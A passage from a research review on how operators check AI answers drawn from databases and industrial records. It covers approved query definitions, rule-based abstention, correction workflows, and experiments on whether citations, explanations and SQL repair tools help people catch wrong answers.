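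The people in these roles can read a query but may not know what counts as a seal failure. A developer can confirm that the SQL counts distinct pumps, but only the reliability engineers can say whether it should leave out routine replacements, so a sound approval needs both.

### An agent that decides by rule

Approved definitions can also determine whether the system should answer. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, an agent from August 2026 that uses fixed rules to decide this. It relies on a semantic layer, a file that defines each business term and how to calculate it. If the layer defines one metric called "gross revenue", the agent can proceed with a question about it. A question about "revenue" matches two metrics, so the agent asks which one the user means. It abstains if the requested period or concept isn't in the data, and refuses requests to change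 the data.

A small model with 7 billion parameters suggests which metric a phrase refers to and writes the SQL. Before the query runs, fixed checks look for unknown tables, retired columns and forbidden joins. Afterwards, they confirm that the query applied the filters and period the definition requires and that the result isn't empty or impossible. Lee also tried letting the model choose between competing metrics, but its choices were guesses. This produced four wrong answers on truly ambiguous questions for every needless clarification it avoided elsewhere.

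Lee tested QueryProof once on 80 tasks about two invented companies. In many of them, the right response was to ask, abstain or refuse. The agent responded correctly in 54% of the tasks, compared with 30% for a model with 32 billion parameters that received the questions directly. Both scored 50% on the 32 ordinary questions, so the whole gain came from the other tasks.

QueryProof gave 37 answers. The 24 it gave to answerable questions were all correct, but it should have asked for clarification or abstained on the other 13. It also declined 12 questions it could have answered and asked for needless clarification on four. An operator would often get no immediate answer from such an agent but would rarely get a wrong number from it on an answerable question.

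The test is weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the effect. The larger model was given none of the definitions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the information they contain. Lee alone designed the data, the questions and the rules, and found five phrases in the rules that could only have come from the test questions. He removed them before the test, but earlier design choices may still reflect the questions. The 80 tasks came from only ten templates, and allowing for this makes the gain statistically uncertain.

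Lee also found that the fixed checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 16% of the answers that passed during development were wrong in one set of questions, and 33% in another. Both rounds of checks use the same definitions, so neither catches a mistake in a definition.

### Giving the model less to do

Some industrial designs limit the model's role further, so there is less to verify. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker, runs at two gas plants. When a turbine shuts itself down, engineers trace the alarm back through tens of thousands of connected signals and logic blocks to find what could have triggered it. The assistant stores these connections as a graph, which has 221,406 nodes at one site.

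The system allows eight operations on the graph, such as listing what produces a signal or tracing everything upstream of it. A question passes through four stages:

1. Rules assign the question to one of the eight operations. If they can't, a model does so or declares the question unsupported, in which case the assistant abstains.
2. Software looks up the names in the question. Some block names occur in more than 150 places, so if a name is ambiguous the assistant lists the candidates and asks.
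3. Fixed code carries out the operation and records whether it reached a limit, such as ten steps of tracing.
4. A model explains the result in words. It can't change the graph that the engineer sees.

An earlier version let a model plan its own steps through the graph. On 40 questions, each asked three times, the version with fixed steps scored 94% for correctness and the earlier one 85%. The fixed version retrieved the same nodes each time a question was repeated, while the earlier one's retrievals overlapped by 61% on average. A model scored the answers, and all the questions concerned the surroundings of a single alarm, so the consistency is better established than the accuracy. The explanation can still be wrong, but the engineer can check it against the graph displayed beside it.

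The project also shows the value of finding the authoritative source. The team first had a vision model read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF that engineers routinely exchanged. Only 51% of the connections the model extracted were correct. Controls engineers then told the team that their design software could export the same information as a table, which the system loads in under ten seconds.

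*IndustryAssetEQA* addresses more open-ended questions, such as why a machine failed or whether to open a work order, and checks the evidence the model cites. Shyalika, Patel and Sheth (2026) first convert sensor readings and maintenance logs into stored facts, such as a machine's average vibration over 24 hours. The model must cite the facts behind its answer in a fixed format. A program confirms that each cited fact, sensor window and measurement exists in the store. If a check fails, a safety gate sends the answer to a person.

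Ten experts compared the system with a model working alone on 22 questions. Severe overclaims fell from 28% of answers to 2%. The full system also had a knowledge base of failure types and a risk model, so this drop can't be credited to the citation check alone. But when Shyalika and colleagues removed the citation requirement, a combined score for format, citations and diagnosis dropped from 0.89 to 0.19. They tested the system only on existing datasets, not in a working plant.

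Checking that a fact exists doesn't show that it supports the answer. If the pump answer cited W1, W2 and W3, this check would pass it, because all three work orders exist. Even in the full system, the evidence supported the explanation in only 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

IBM's maintenance assistant checks a model's conclusions against fixed rules. In *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model rate equipment as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", while rules rated it separately from the same evidence. Adding the rules' criteria to the model's instructions raised agreement between the two ratings from about 70% to about 90%. In a trial with about 1,500 pieces of equipment, practitioners still overrode some ratings, mainly because they knew about local conditions or planned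 changes that weren't in the data. Systems with automated checks therefore still need a way to record what practitioners know.

### Making a correction last

When the planner discovers that P-22 is at North, three different things could need correcting:

| What is wrong | Pump example | Who may correct it | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | This query counts work orders | The operator who asked | That operator, this time |
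| The definition | A pump's site should come from the register | The owners of the data, through an authorised author | Everyone whose question uses the definition |
| The stored record | W5 has no site | Whoever is responsible for the work order, in the maintenance system | Everyone who reads the record, in any program |

A correction made in the wrong place can be lost or affect too many answers. If the planner edits only the query, the next planner gets 3 again. Filling in the site on W5 corrects that record for everyone who reads it, but the next work order with a blank site will cause the same error. Changing the definition fixes the answers to all such questions, but one planner shouldn't be able to do it alone, because excluding routine replacements for one report would also change every other department's figures.

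The systems don't let the assistant change stored records. Genie's generated queries can only read data, and GE Vernova's assistant can't write to the plant's control system. An operator who finds a wrong record therefore has to correct it in the system that holds it, or report it to someone who can.

In *Plant Memory*, Raj (2026) proposes a way to collect corrections without editing the records. The system reads maintenance work orders, which are short and full of abbreviations like "brg chng" for a bearing change, and extracts statements such as "this order concerns bearing wear". It stores each statement with a confidence score, the words it came from and a status. The status starts as "proposed" and changes to "verified" or "rejected" when a person decides, and the system records that person's name and the time.

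A review queue lists the proposed statements, starting with those with the lowest confidence. The reviewer can verify, correct or reject each one, and an audit log records every decision. The original rows never change. When new work orders arrive, the system rebuilds its knowledge from all the files and keeps each earlier decision if the extracted value has not changed. For example, if a technician's remark on W5 mentioned the North pump house, the system could propose North as the site, a planner could confirm it once, and later answers could use it while the original field stayed blank.

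The system handles definitions separately. When it finds a term that isn't in its vocabulary, it proposes a change, and an engineer can add the term, treat it as a synonym or reject it. AI assistants can query the verified knowledge, but they can only add proposals. The system also requests knowledge that nobody has written down. When a machine has failed repeatedly in the same way and most of the failures have no recorded cause, the system sends a question to the technician who worked on them most often.

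In a test on 400 synthetic work orders, Plant Memory identified the right main cause for 82% of 28 recurring failures, compared with 54% for choosing the most common entry in the original cause column. Raj also wrote the program that generated the work orders, and expects lower accuracy on real ones. No technicians took part, and he thinks the main operational risk is that they may be unwilling to work through the queue. The prototype has no log-in, so it can't yet restrict who may approve what.

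### Definitions that go stale

An approved query can become wrong while people still trust it. The organisation described earlier stopped filling in its location column and got 2 chemical sites instead of 213. If someone had approved that query while the column was still in use, the wrong answer would now be marked as approved.

Rules can catch some of these changes. In Lee's test, eight questions involved a column that the company had renamed or retired. QueryProof handled all eight correctly and the larger model handled none, because QueryProof compares its definitions with the columns that exist. An abandoned column that still exists would pass this check. GE Vernova avoids the problem for control logic by rebuilding the whole graph from a new export after each configuration change. This works because the export is the authoritative record of the control logic, but no program can export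 what a plant currently means by "failure".

Databricks and Snowflake both let authors test the system with questions whose answers they have written. Databricks marks each result "Correct" or "Needs Review". Such tests show when the assistant departs from the approved answer, but not when the approved answer is out of date. Outdated answers are more likely to be missed when the approved queries themselves serve as the test, as in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations*, because a system that reproduces an outdated query will pass. Snowflake's optional field for the approval date would, if filled in, help an owner find old entries, but someone still has to review them.

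### Questions that nobody has approved

Approved queries cover the questions that someone anticipated. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* describes a system that automatically proposes up to ten new entries at a time, based on questions that users often ask in similar forms and that no existing entry covers. Routine questions therefore gain coverage quickly. A question that comes up only once, during a breakdown, won't qualify, although an error there may do the most harm.

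When no approved definition covers a question, a system can abstain or let the model write a new query. GE Vernova's assistant abstains outside its eight operations, which suits a narrow task but would frustrate a planner with varied questions. Genie lets the model write a new query, and the answer then needs all the checks that approval was meant to replace. If the screen marks approved answers, the operator can at least tell them apart from answers produced by new queries.

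### What an approval mark covers

The mark may lead users to trust an answer too much. It shows that a person found the query correct for a particular question, but it doesn't cover the model's decision that a new question is the same one. Suppose a planner asks how many seal failures North had in the third quarter, and the system uses the approved query that counts pumps with seal failures. It returns four, but there were five failures because P-11 failed twice. The wrong answer still carries the mark, and nothing alerts the planner to the error. The model can also fill in a missing detail wrongly, for instance by using calendar quarters at a plant whose financial year starts in April. Even a correct query can return a wrong answer if the records are wrong.

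A more exact label than "verified" would reduce the risk. The screen could show "Counts different pumps with a seal failure, by site; approved by the reliability team in March 2026", followed by the site and dates that the model filled in. The planner who wanted the number of failures could then see that the answer counts pumps. Snowflake's entries already have fields for the approved question, the approver and the date, which cover most of this information. This design still relies on the planner to read the label and notice the mismatch.

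## Whether displayed sources make people check

Designers who want to show source records expect operators to read them and notice errors, but operators might instead trust an answer more because the records are there, without reading them. Both possibilities have experimental support. In one experiment with 308 members of the public, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources. In another, physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

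Much of this conflict comes from differences in whether people open the source, whether they get raw evidence or an argument for the answer, and whether the source addresses the claim itself or only its topic. Nearly all the experiments used articles, web pages or medical texts, so their results may not all hold for database rows.

### Whether people open the source

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its responses included three links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither.

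When Theta gave no explanation, links had the effect an interface should have. They lowered participants' agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised their agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they left the links unopened and 19.5% when there were none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Even they usually got the wrong answer when Theta was wrong, although the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate.

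A source can make an answer seem more credible even if the reader never opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those shown citations got results from a web search on the answer, while the rest got results picked at random from searches on other people's questions.

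Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address was enough to count as checking. They put less trust in the answers they checked. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

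Trust may have been lower because people saw from the address that the citation was irrelevant, or because those who already doubted the answer were more likely to look. Ding and colleagues also measured trust rather than decisions, so their experiment shows that a citation can make people trust an answer more, but not how many more wrong answers they accept as a result.

People rarely check sources in commercial chatbots either. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

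People open far more of the evidence when it is on the same screen as the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Two evidence documents appeared in boxes beside each verdict, and one click opened them. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none.

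The boxes probably helped because people didn't have to visit another website, but the task may also have encouraged checking. Warren and colleagues told participants to decide whether to rely on the verdict or do more research, and gave them up to five minutes per claim. That is a stronger prompt to check than a planner gets when reading a number on a screen.

Participants still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the right ones. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts they would have used without it. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for them, whereas a planner who rejects an answer has to find another one.

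These results support placing the work orders directly below the pump count rather than linking to the maintenance system. A link would make the answer seem somewhat more authoritative, but most planners would probably not open it.

### Raw evidence and arguments for the answer

Showing people the evidence encourages them to check it, but adding an explanation makes them check less. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants who saw only the verdict and a certainty score opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation.

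Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared raw text with an explanation. They asked 162 people to check details that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers replaced about 30% of them with plausible wrong answers that the model wrote, such as Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study in Scotland.

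For support, each participant had either the full article, the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, or an explanation written by a model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
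| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The last two rows follow from the acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. A perfect checker would have accepted 70%. People shown the explanation accepted far more than that and missed more than half of the errors. People shown the passages caught the most errors but also rejected about one in six right answers.

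This difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people given the explanation accepted nearly all the right answers, and most of the answers were right. They were as confident in their judgements as the others, at 4.2 out of 5. They trusted the system that had extracted the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the full article and 4.3 among those given the passages.

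The difference would be even harder to see in a system that is usually right. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment. For every 1,000 answers, they would make these mistakes:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 13 | 87 |
| Three passages | 10 | 151 |
| Model's explanation | 30 | 18 |

The explanation would lead to the fewest total mistakes, 48, compared with 100 for the full article and 161 for the passages. But people would accept three times as many wrong answers with the explanation as with the passages. Which design is better depends on whether accepting a false stock count or needlessly rechecking a correct one does more harm. People may check differently when errors are rare, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

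Faster checking helps only if people still catch the errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers in an average of 47 seconds when the interface highlighted the supporting facts, compared with 62 seconds without highlights.

The kind of support made no significant difference to how accurately people judged short facts, such as a location or the name of a technology. They judged complex answers, such as a list or summary of the threats to a species, significantly more accurately with the full article than with the explanation. They were also less accurate with the passages than with the full article, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

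People shown the explanation accepted more of these complex answers than people shown the full article, and people shown the passages accepted fewer. Irons and colleagues suggest that three paragraphs may not have been enough to confirm a summary, so people rejected it. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The experiment was also a hard test for explanations. The researchers told the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. The model sometimes explained that the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. But they had told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so participants had reason to treat an argument for the answer as an independent check. Explanations from a verifier told to look for faults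 might have led to better decisions.

Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants had barely or never opened the support, so their results show how well people judge after looking at it but don't measure how many people would look.

Kim and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%, and with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also removed most of the benefit of links. Participants agreed with wrong answers 68.2% of the time when the answers had links but no explanation, and 76.9% of the time when they had both. These explanations were also one-sided, because the researchers got them by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

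Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself, so they still accepted most of these answers when the evidence against them was in the same paragraph. For example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the accompanying text put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference.

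Explanations did not significantly change how often participants used the system's wrong verdicts in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Participants used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the system's certainty. The explanations quoted passages from documents on the same screen, so readers could compare the two. One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Explanations may therefore be safer when the raw evidence is beside them, but the experiment did not test explanations without the evidence.

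A database assistant can easily produce the riskier kind of explanation, because a model asked to justify the pump count may repeat its mistake.

### Whether the source bears on the claim

People can read the raw evidence carefully and still accept a wrong answer if the evidence is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. They used CORA, an assistant that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used.

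Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. They answered the question alone.
2. They saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, so any physician who missed an error had already been shown the evidence and asked to judge it. The interface hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a source's reputation can't explain why physicians deferred to it.

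Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Some physicians might also have corrected themselves just by taking a second look.

The two reliance rates were almost equal. Physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. The rates diverged sharply when Chanda and colleagues separated the cases by how the physician had rated the citations:

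| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer in 92% of cases when no citation seemed to support it, but in 34.8% when one did.

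These percentages are based on only 48 decisions. If physicians had kept their own answer in three more of the 23 supported cases, the 34.8% would have been 47.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss as an obvious result of the small sample, but its size is very uncertain.

The researchers also did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already unsure of their own answer may have found a passage more convincing and been readier to switch. To show that apparent support causes people to switch, an experiment would have to randomly attach passages of different quality to right and wrong answers.

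Physicians had reason to take the citations seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% otherwise. But the ratings were a poor guide in the most important cases, where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. In 23 of those 48 cases, the physician still saw support for CORA.

Chanda and colleagues think the problem is that a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that would make the answer correct. Such a passage may be worse than none because it makes the answer look checked. They suggest that interfaces show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

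In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), some participants reviewing an AI agent's work also accepted wrong results because evidence was present. One wrote that the agent "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others accepted a result because the agent's steps seemed logical, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed some screenshots.

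*HANSEL* (2026) reports a better outcome with an interface that extracts the evidence behind a web agent's answer and lets people explore it. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 67.9% of trials, compared with 60.7% with a baseline interface. When the agent was right, they did so in 96.4% of trials, compared with 89.3% with the baseline. The gains are modest, but accuracy improved in both cases.

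An interface can also compare each claim with its source for the reader. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one for questions about scientific papers in *PaperTrail*. It splits a model's answer into claims, matches each to claims and evidence in the papers, and marks the answer's unsupported claims. It also lists claims from the papers that the answer left out.

Twenty-six NASA researchers tested PaperTrail. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface that showed the source passage behind a highlighted sentence.

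Trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the simpler interface (4.22), but the researchers didn't edit the drafts more. On a scale where 1 means no changes, reliance on the draft was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, not a significant difference. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the instructions suggested 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

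The study suggests that people can become more doubtful without acting on their doubts. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words the participants changed, not whether they removed errors. A participant who found and corrected one false figure would still score close to 1. To find out whether PaperTrail helps, Martin-Boyle and colleagues would need to count the errors left in the finished texts.

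### From documents to database rows

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most similar to checking an answer drawn from a database. Their system answers questions about records of website visits and links each figure to the steps that produced it. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.30% of users drop out between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. The reader can't tell whether this is a share of all visitors or only of those who added an item.

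Pointing at the figure opens a panel with the calculation. The system selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices and found that 67.3% had added an item and 36% had started to pay. The difference is 31.3% of all those visitors, but it would be 46.5% of those who had added an item. A product manager who had assumed the percentage was based on the smaller group could see the misunderstanding without reading code.

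Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing these panels with program code and with no explanation. In the first, where every claim was correct, people rated the claims more accurate with the panels than with no explanation. In the second, which included planted errors, people rated the wrong claims less accurate with the panels than with either code or no explanation.

This is encouraging because the panels moved judgements of right and wrong claims in opposite directions. However, participants only rated how accurate the claims seemed and did not have to act on them. The panels also showed steps and intermediate results rather than individual records, so the experiments support a mixture of the first two views but don't test source records alone. Two of the five researchers work at the company Adaptive Machines.

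Tables of evidence may be harder to use. *VArify* (2026) describes people who checked a model's answers about food, chemicals and disease against tables. They tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for entries that matched it, and they had trouble following a relationship across several rows. These observations are consistent with people trusting structured evidence too much, but they don't measure how many errors people missed.

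A planner who checked the pump count this way could easily miss the mistake, because each of the three work orders matches the question on its own. The planner would have to compare them to see that one pump appears more than once.

A count differs from most of the facts in these experiments because no single row can show that it is right, whereas one sentence in an article can show that a study took place in Scotland and not in Alberta. Irons and colleagues' results for lists and summaries are therefore probably a better guide to counts than their results for short facts. The full article worked best for those complex answers, but the equivalent in a plant is the whole table of work orders, which may be far too long to read.

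How the system selects the evidence also matters. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, a keyword search chose the passages from the article, so a passage could contradict the wrong answer. In a database, the faulty query selects the rows behind the answer, so users can't tell from those rows what the query left out. CORA's citations are more like database rows, because the model listed the passages it had used. This may be one reason its wrong answers so often seemed supported, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

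Records from operational databases may also seem more authoritative than text because they consist largely of numbers, codes and dates. Warren and colleagues hid the sources of their documents, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. One wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data".

On the other hand, operators know their own records much better than the participants in most of these experiments knew the material. Few people could have recalled the population of South America, and the articles about threatened animals were probably new to their readers. A planner may remember that P-22 was in the workshop in August. The physicians' results show that expertise in a field isn't always enough, but remembering a particular repair may help more.

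An experiment could test whether source rows help operators find errors or only make them more confident. Researchers would give operators right and wrong answers from their own database, with and without the source rows, and count how many wrong answers they catch before accepting them. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose a similar test for query interfaces, in which researchers would insert queries that run but return wrong results and count how often users catch the error before accepting the query.

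## Whether people can find the error in a query

The condition that removed W5 and W7 from the pump count is in the query, so a planner who reads it closely could find the condition. Editable steps help only if people find such errors. In experiments, people who didn't know SQL accepted about half of the wrong answers they judged, and those who did submitted many wrong queries that looked right.

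### Judging an answer from its explanation

In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell that a query is wrong, without asking them to repair it. They gave 97 students with no programming background 30 questions from Spider, each with an answer from a model, and asked whether the answer was right. The model, a trained version of T5-base (a small language model from 2019), answered 17 of the questions correctly and 13 incorrectly.

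Each student saw one of three explanations. The first was a confidence score. The second added highlighting on the words in the question that had most influenced the query. The third also described the query step by step in plain English, with the data for each step.

| Explanation | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | All judgements correct | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
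| Score | 49.5% | 68.8% | 60.4% | 17 s |
| Score and highlighted words | 48.6% | 68.6% | 59.9% | 18 s |
| Score, highlighted words and steps | 45.3% | 72.8% | 60.9% | 36 s |

Accepting every answer would have scored 57%, and students who read the explanations did only about four points better. The steps doubled the reading time without helping students tell right answers from wrong ones. Students who saw the steps accepted about four percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than students who saw only a score. With about 30 students in each group, this difference could be chance, but if it is real, the steps made students more trusting of the answers in general.

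Such judgements would be even less useful with a better model. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and operators behave like the students who saw the steps. For every 1,000 answers, they would catch 23 of the 50 errors and reject 259 of the 950 right answers. They would probably reject fewer right answers once they learned that errors were rare, but they might then catch fewer errors too.

Students who spent longer on the highlighted words or the steps judged more accurately. Careful reading may have improved their accuracy, or the more careful students may just have taken longer.

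The program also told the students after each judgement whether they had been right, which is help that operators don't get. Even so, accuracy fell over the session among students who saw only the score and among those who saw the steps. It rose only among those who saw the highlighted words without the steps, and Rai and colleagues conclude that a medium amount of explanation works best. There is little support for this in the overall accuracy, which was slightly lowest in that group.

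Trust in the system fell in all three groups during the study, but least among the students who saw highlighted words. Rai and colleagues count the smaller fall in favour of the medium explanation. But one student described the model as "often wrong but still convincing", and the students had accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a larger fall in trust might have served them better.

Rai and colleagues suggest helping users ask related questions and compare the answers. For example, the planner could follow "How many pumps had a seal failure?" with "Which pumps were they?" If the model built the second query the same way, the list would show P-11 twice.

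### The errors people have to find

The errors themselves are part of what makes them hard to find. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) classifies the wrong queries written by three models from 2020 and 2021 (SmBoP, BRIDGE and GAZP) and by DIN-SQL, a 2023 method that uses GPT-4. On 2,288 questions from Spider, GAZP wrote 1,062 wrong queries and DIN-SQL wrote 304.

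The researchers classified each error by the part of the SQL where it occurred, such as the filter or the join, and by what the model got wrong, such as a table, a column or a value. They counted 48 types of error. Among GPT-4's wrong queries, 42% had an error in the filter, 31% in the choice of what to return and 20% in the join.

Of GPT-4's errors, 92% were on questions that at least one of the older models also got wrong. One such question was how many games all the students had played. The correct query sums a column of game counts, but all four models counted rows in another table, much as the faulty pump query counts work orders. Such a query returns a believable number, and the step "return the number of records" would sound reasonable to someone who had asked "how many".

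Many errors are also small. Changing one word would have corrected 19% of GPT-4's wrong queries. A one-word error takes seconds to fix but can be hard to find, because the rest of the query is right, and so is most of any plain-language version of it.

Some of the errors in this count are probably faults in Spider. For the question "What are the different membership levels?", the reference query returns the number of levels. GPT-4's query listed the levels, as the question asks, but was marked wrong.

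### Repairing a query that is wrong

Ning and colleagues also tested whether interactive tools help people find and repair such errors. They recruited 26 people at a university: nine SQL novices, ten people with some knowledge and seven experienced users. Every query in the experiment was wrong and came from one of the three older models.

For each task, a program randomly assigned the participant either plain SQL editing or one of three tools: DIY, MISP or SQLVis. SQLVis drew the query as a diagram of linked tables and columns. Participants worked for 45 minutes and completed 22 tasks on average.

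| Support | Repaired correctly | Average time per correct repair | Average time on easy queries | People who ranked it most useful | People who ranked it least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain editing | 55% | 110 s | 32 s | 7 | 6 |
| Steps and menus (DIY) | 56% | 111 s | 56 s | 13 | 0 |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 s | 79 s | 5 | 4 |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 s | 96 s | 1 | 16 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.82). If the tools had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 82% of the time. Overall time didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.52), but plain editing was significantly faster on easy queries.

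The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit, however. Each form of support was tested on at most about 140 tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. The researchers also counted a task as plain editing whenever the participant ignored the tool. Experienced users ignored the steps in about half of their tasks, and novices in 14%. The results for plain editing therefore include extra tasks done by the people who knew SQL best, which probably makes plain editing look better than it was.

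The tools may have helped novices, but Ning and colleagues don't report accuracy by skill level. They report that people with little SQL experience liked the explanations, which made long queries easier to understand. Experienced users often found the explanations redundant because they could see the error at a glance.

Most participants said that DIY's steps helped them find the wrong part of a query, but half said the tool was not useful for fixing it. People couldn't add, remove or rearrange a clause through its menus, so they had to edit the SQL themselves, with little help in checking the result. "I did not trust my own edits", one participant said, adding that the tool's suggestions were no more trustworthy. MISP sometimes introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in the output, it also changed the column that linked two tables.

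These are opinions about spotting errors, because the experiment measured only whether the final query was right. Every query people were given contained an error, so the experiment also can't show how often they would have changed a correct one.

It is unclear which errors are hardest to repair, because two breakdowns in the paper differ. In one, people repaired 61% of wrong values and 47% of wrong tables, which suggests that self-contained errors are easier. In the other, they repaired 33% of wrong values and 36% of wrong tables.

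### Why people did better with SQLucid

SQLucid's participants got 85% of their finished tasks right, compared with 56% for the people who used DIY's steps in the experiment by Ning and colleagues. Three of SQLucid's four authors had worked on that experiment, and the tool removed some of the obstacles revealed by it. But much of the gap comes from differences in the studies' design.

The studies differ mainly in how many queries were wrong at the start. Ning and colleagues attribute their result mainly to harder errors than those in earlier tests of the same tools. That doesn't fully explain the contrast with SQLucid, which used SmBoP, one of the models they used, on questions from the same benchmark, Spider. SQLucid's tasks also included Spider's "extra hard" questions, which Ning and colleagues left out. However, in 48% of SQLucid's tasks the first query was already right, and participants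 only had to leave it alone.

It is fairer to compare how many of the wrong queries people repaired. If SQLucid's participants broke none of the right queries, and their unfinished tasks were like the rest, they repaired about 71% of the wrong ones. On the same assumptions, DIY's users in that study repaired about 37%, well below the 56% that Ning and colleagues measured for the same kind of tool. One likely reason is that 17 of the 26 people in the earlier experiment knew some SQL and could edit the query by hand when the menus failed, whereas half of SQLucid's participants had never used SQL.

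For people who can edit SQL, a fair test of SQLucid would compare it with plain editing. Tian and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so nobody knows whether SQLucid would help these people.

SQLucid also made it easier for people to test a repair. After each edit it wrote a new query and a new explanation, and users could inspect the intermediate results again. They did so 3.5 times per task on average. A wrong query took an average of 1.8 edits to fix, so the first edit often wasn't enough, and the participant had to notice that. Removing the intermediate results made little difference to accuracy in the smaller follow-up study, but every version still explained the query again after an edit. The new explanation may be what matters, but no experiment has tested this by removing it.

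### When the users know SQL

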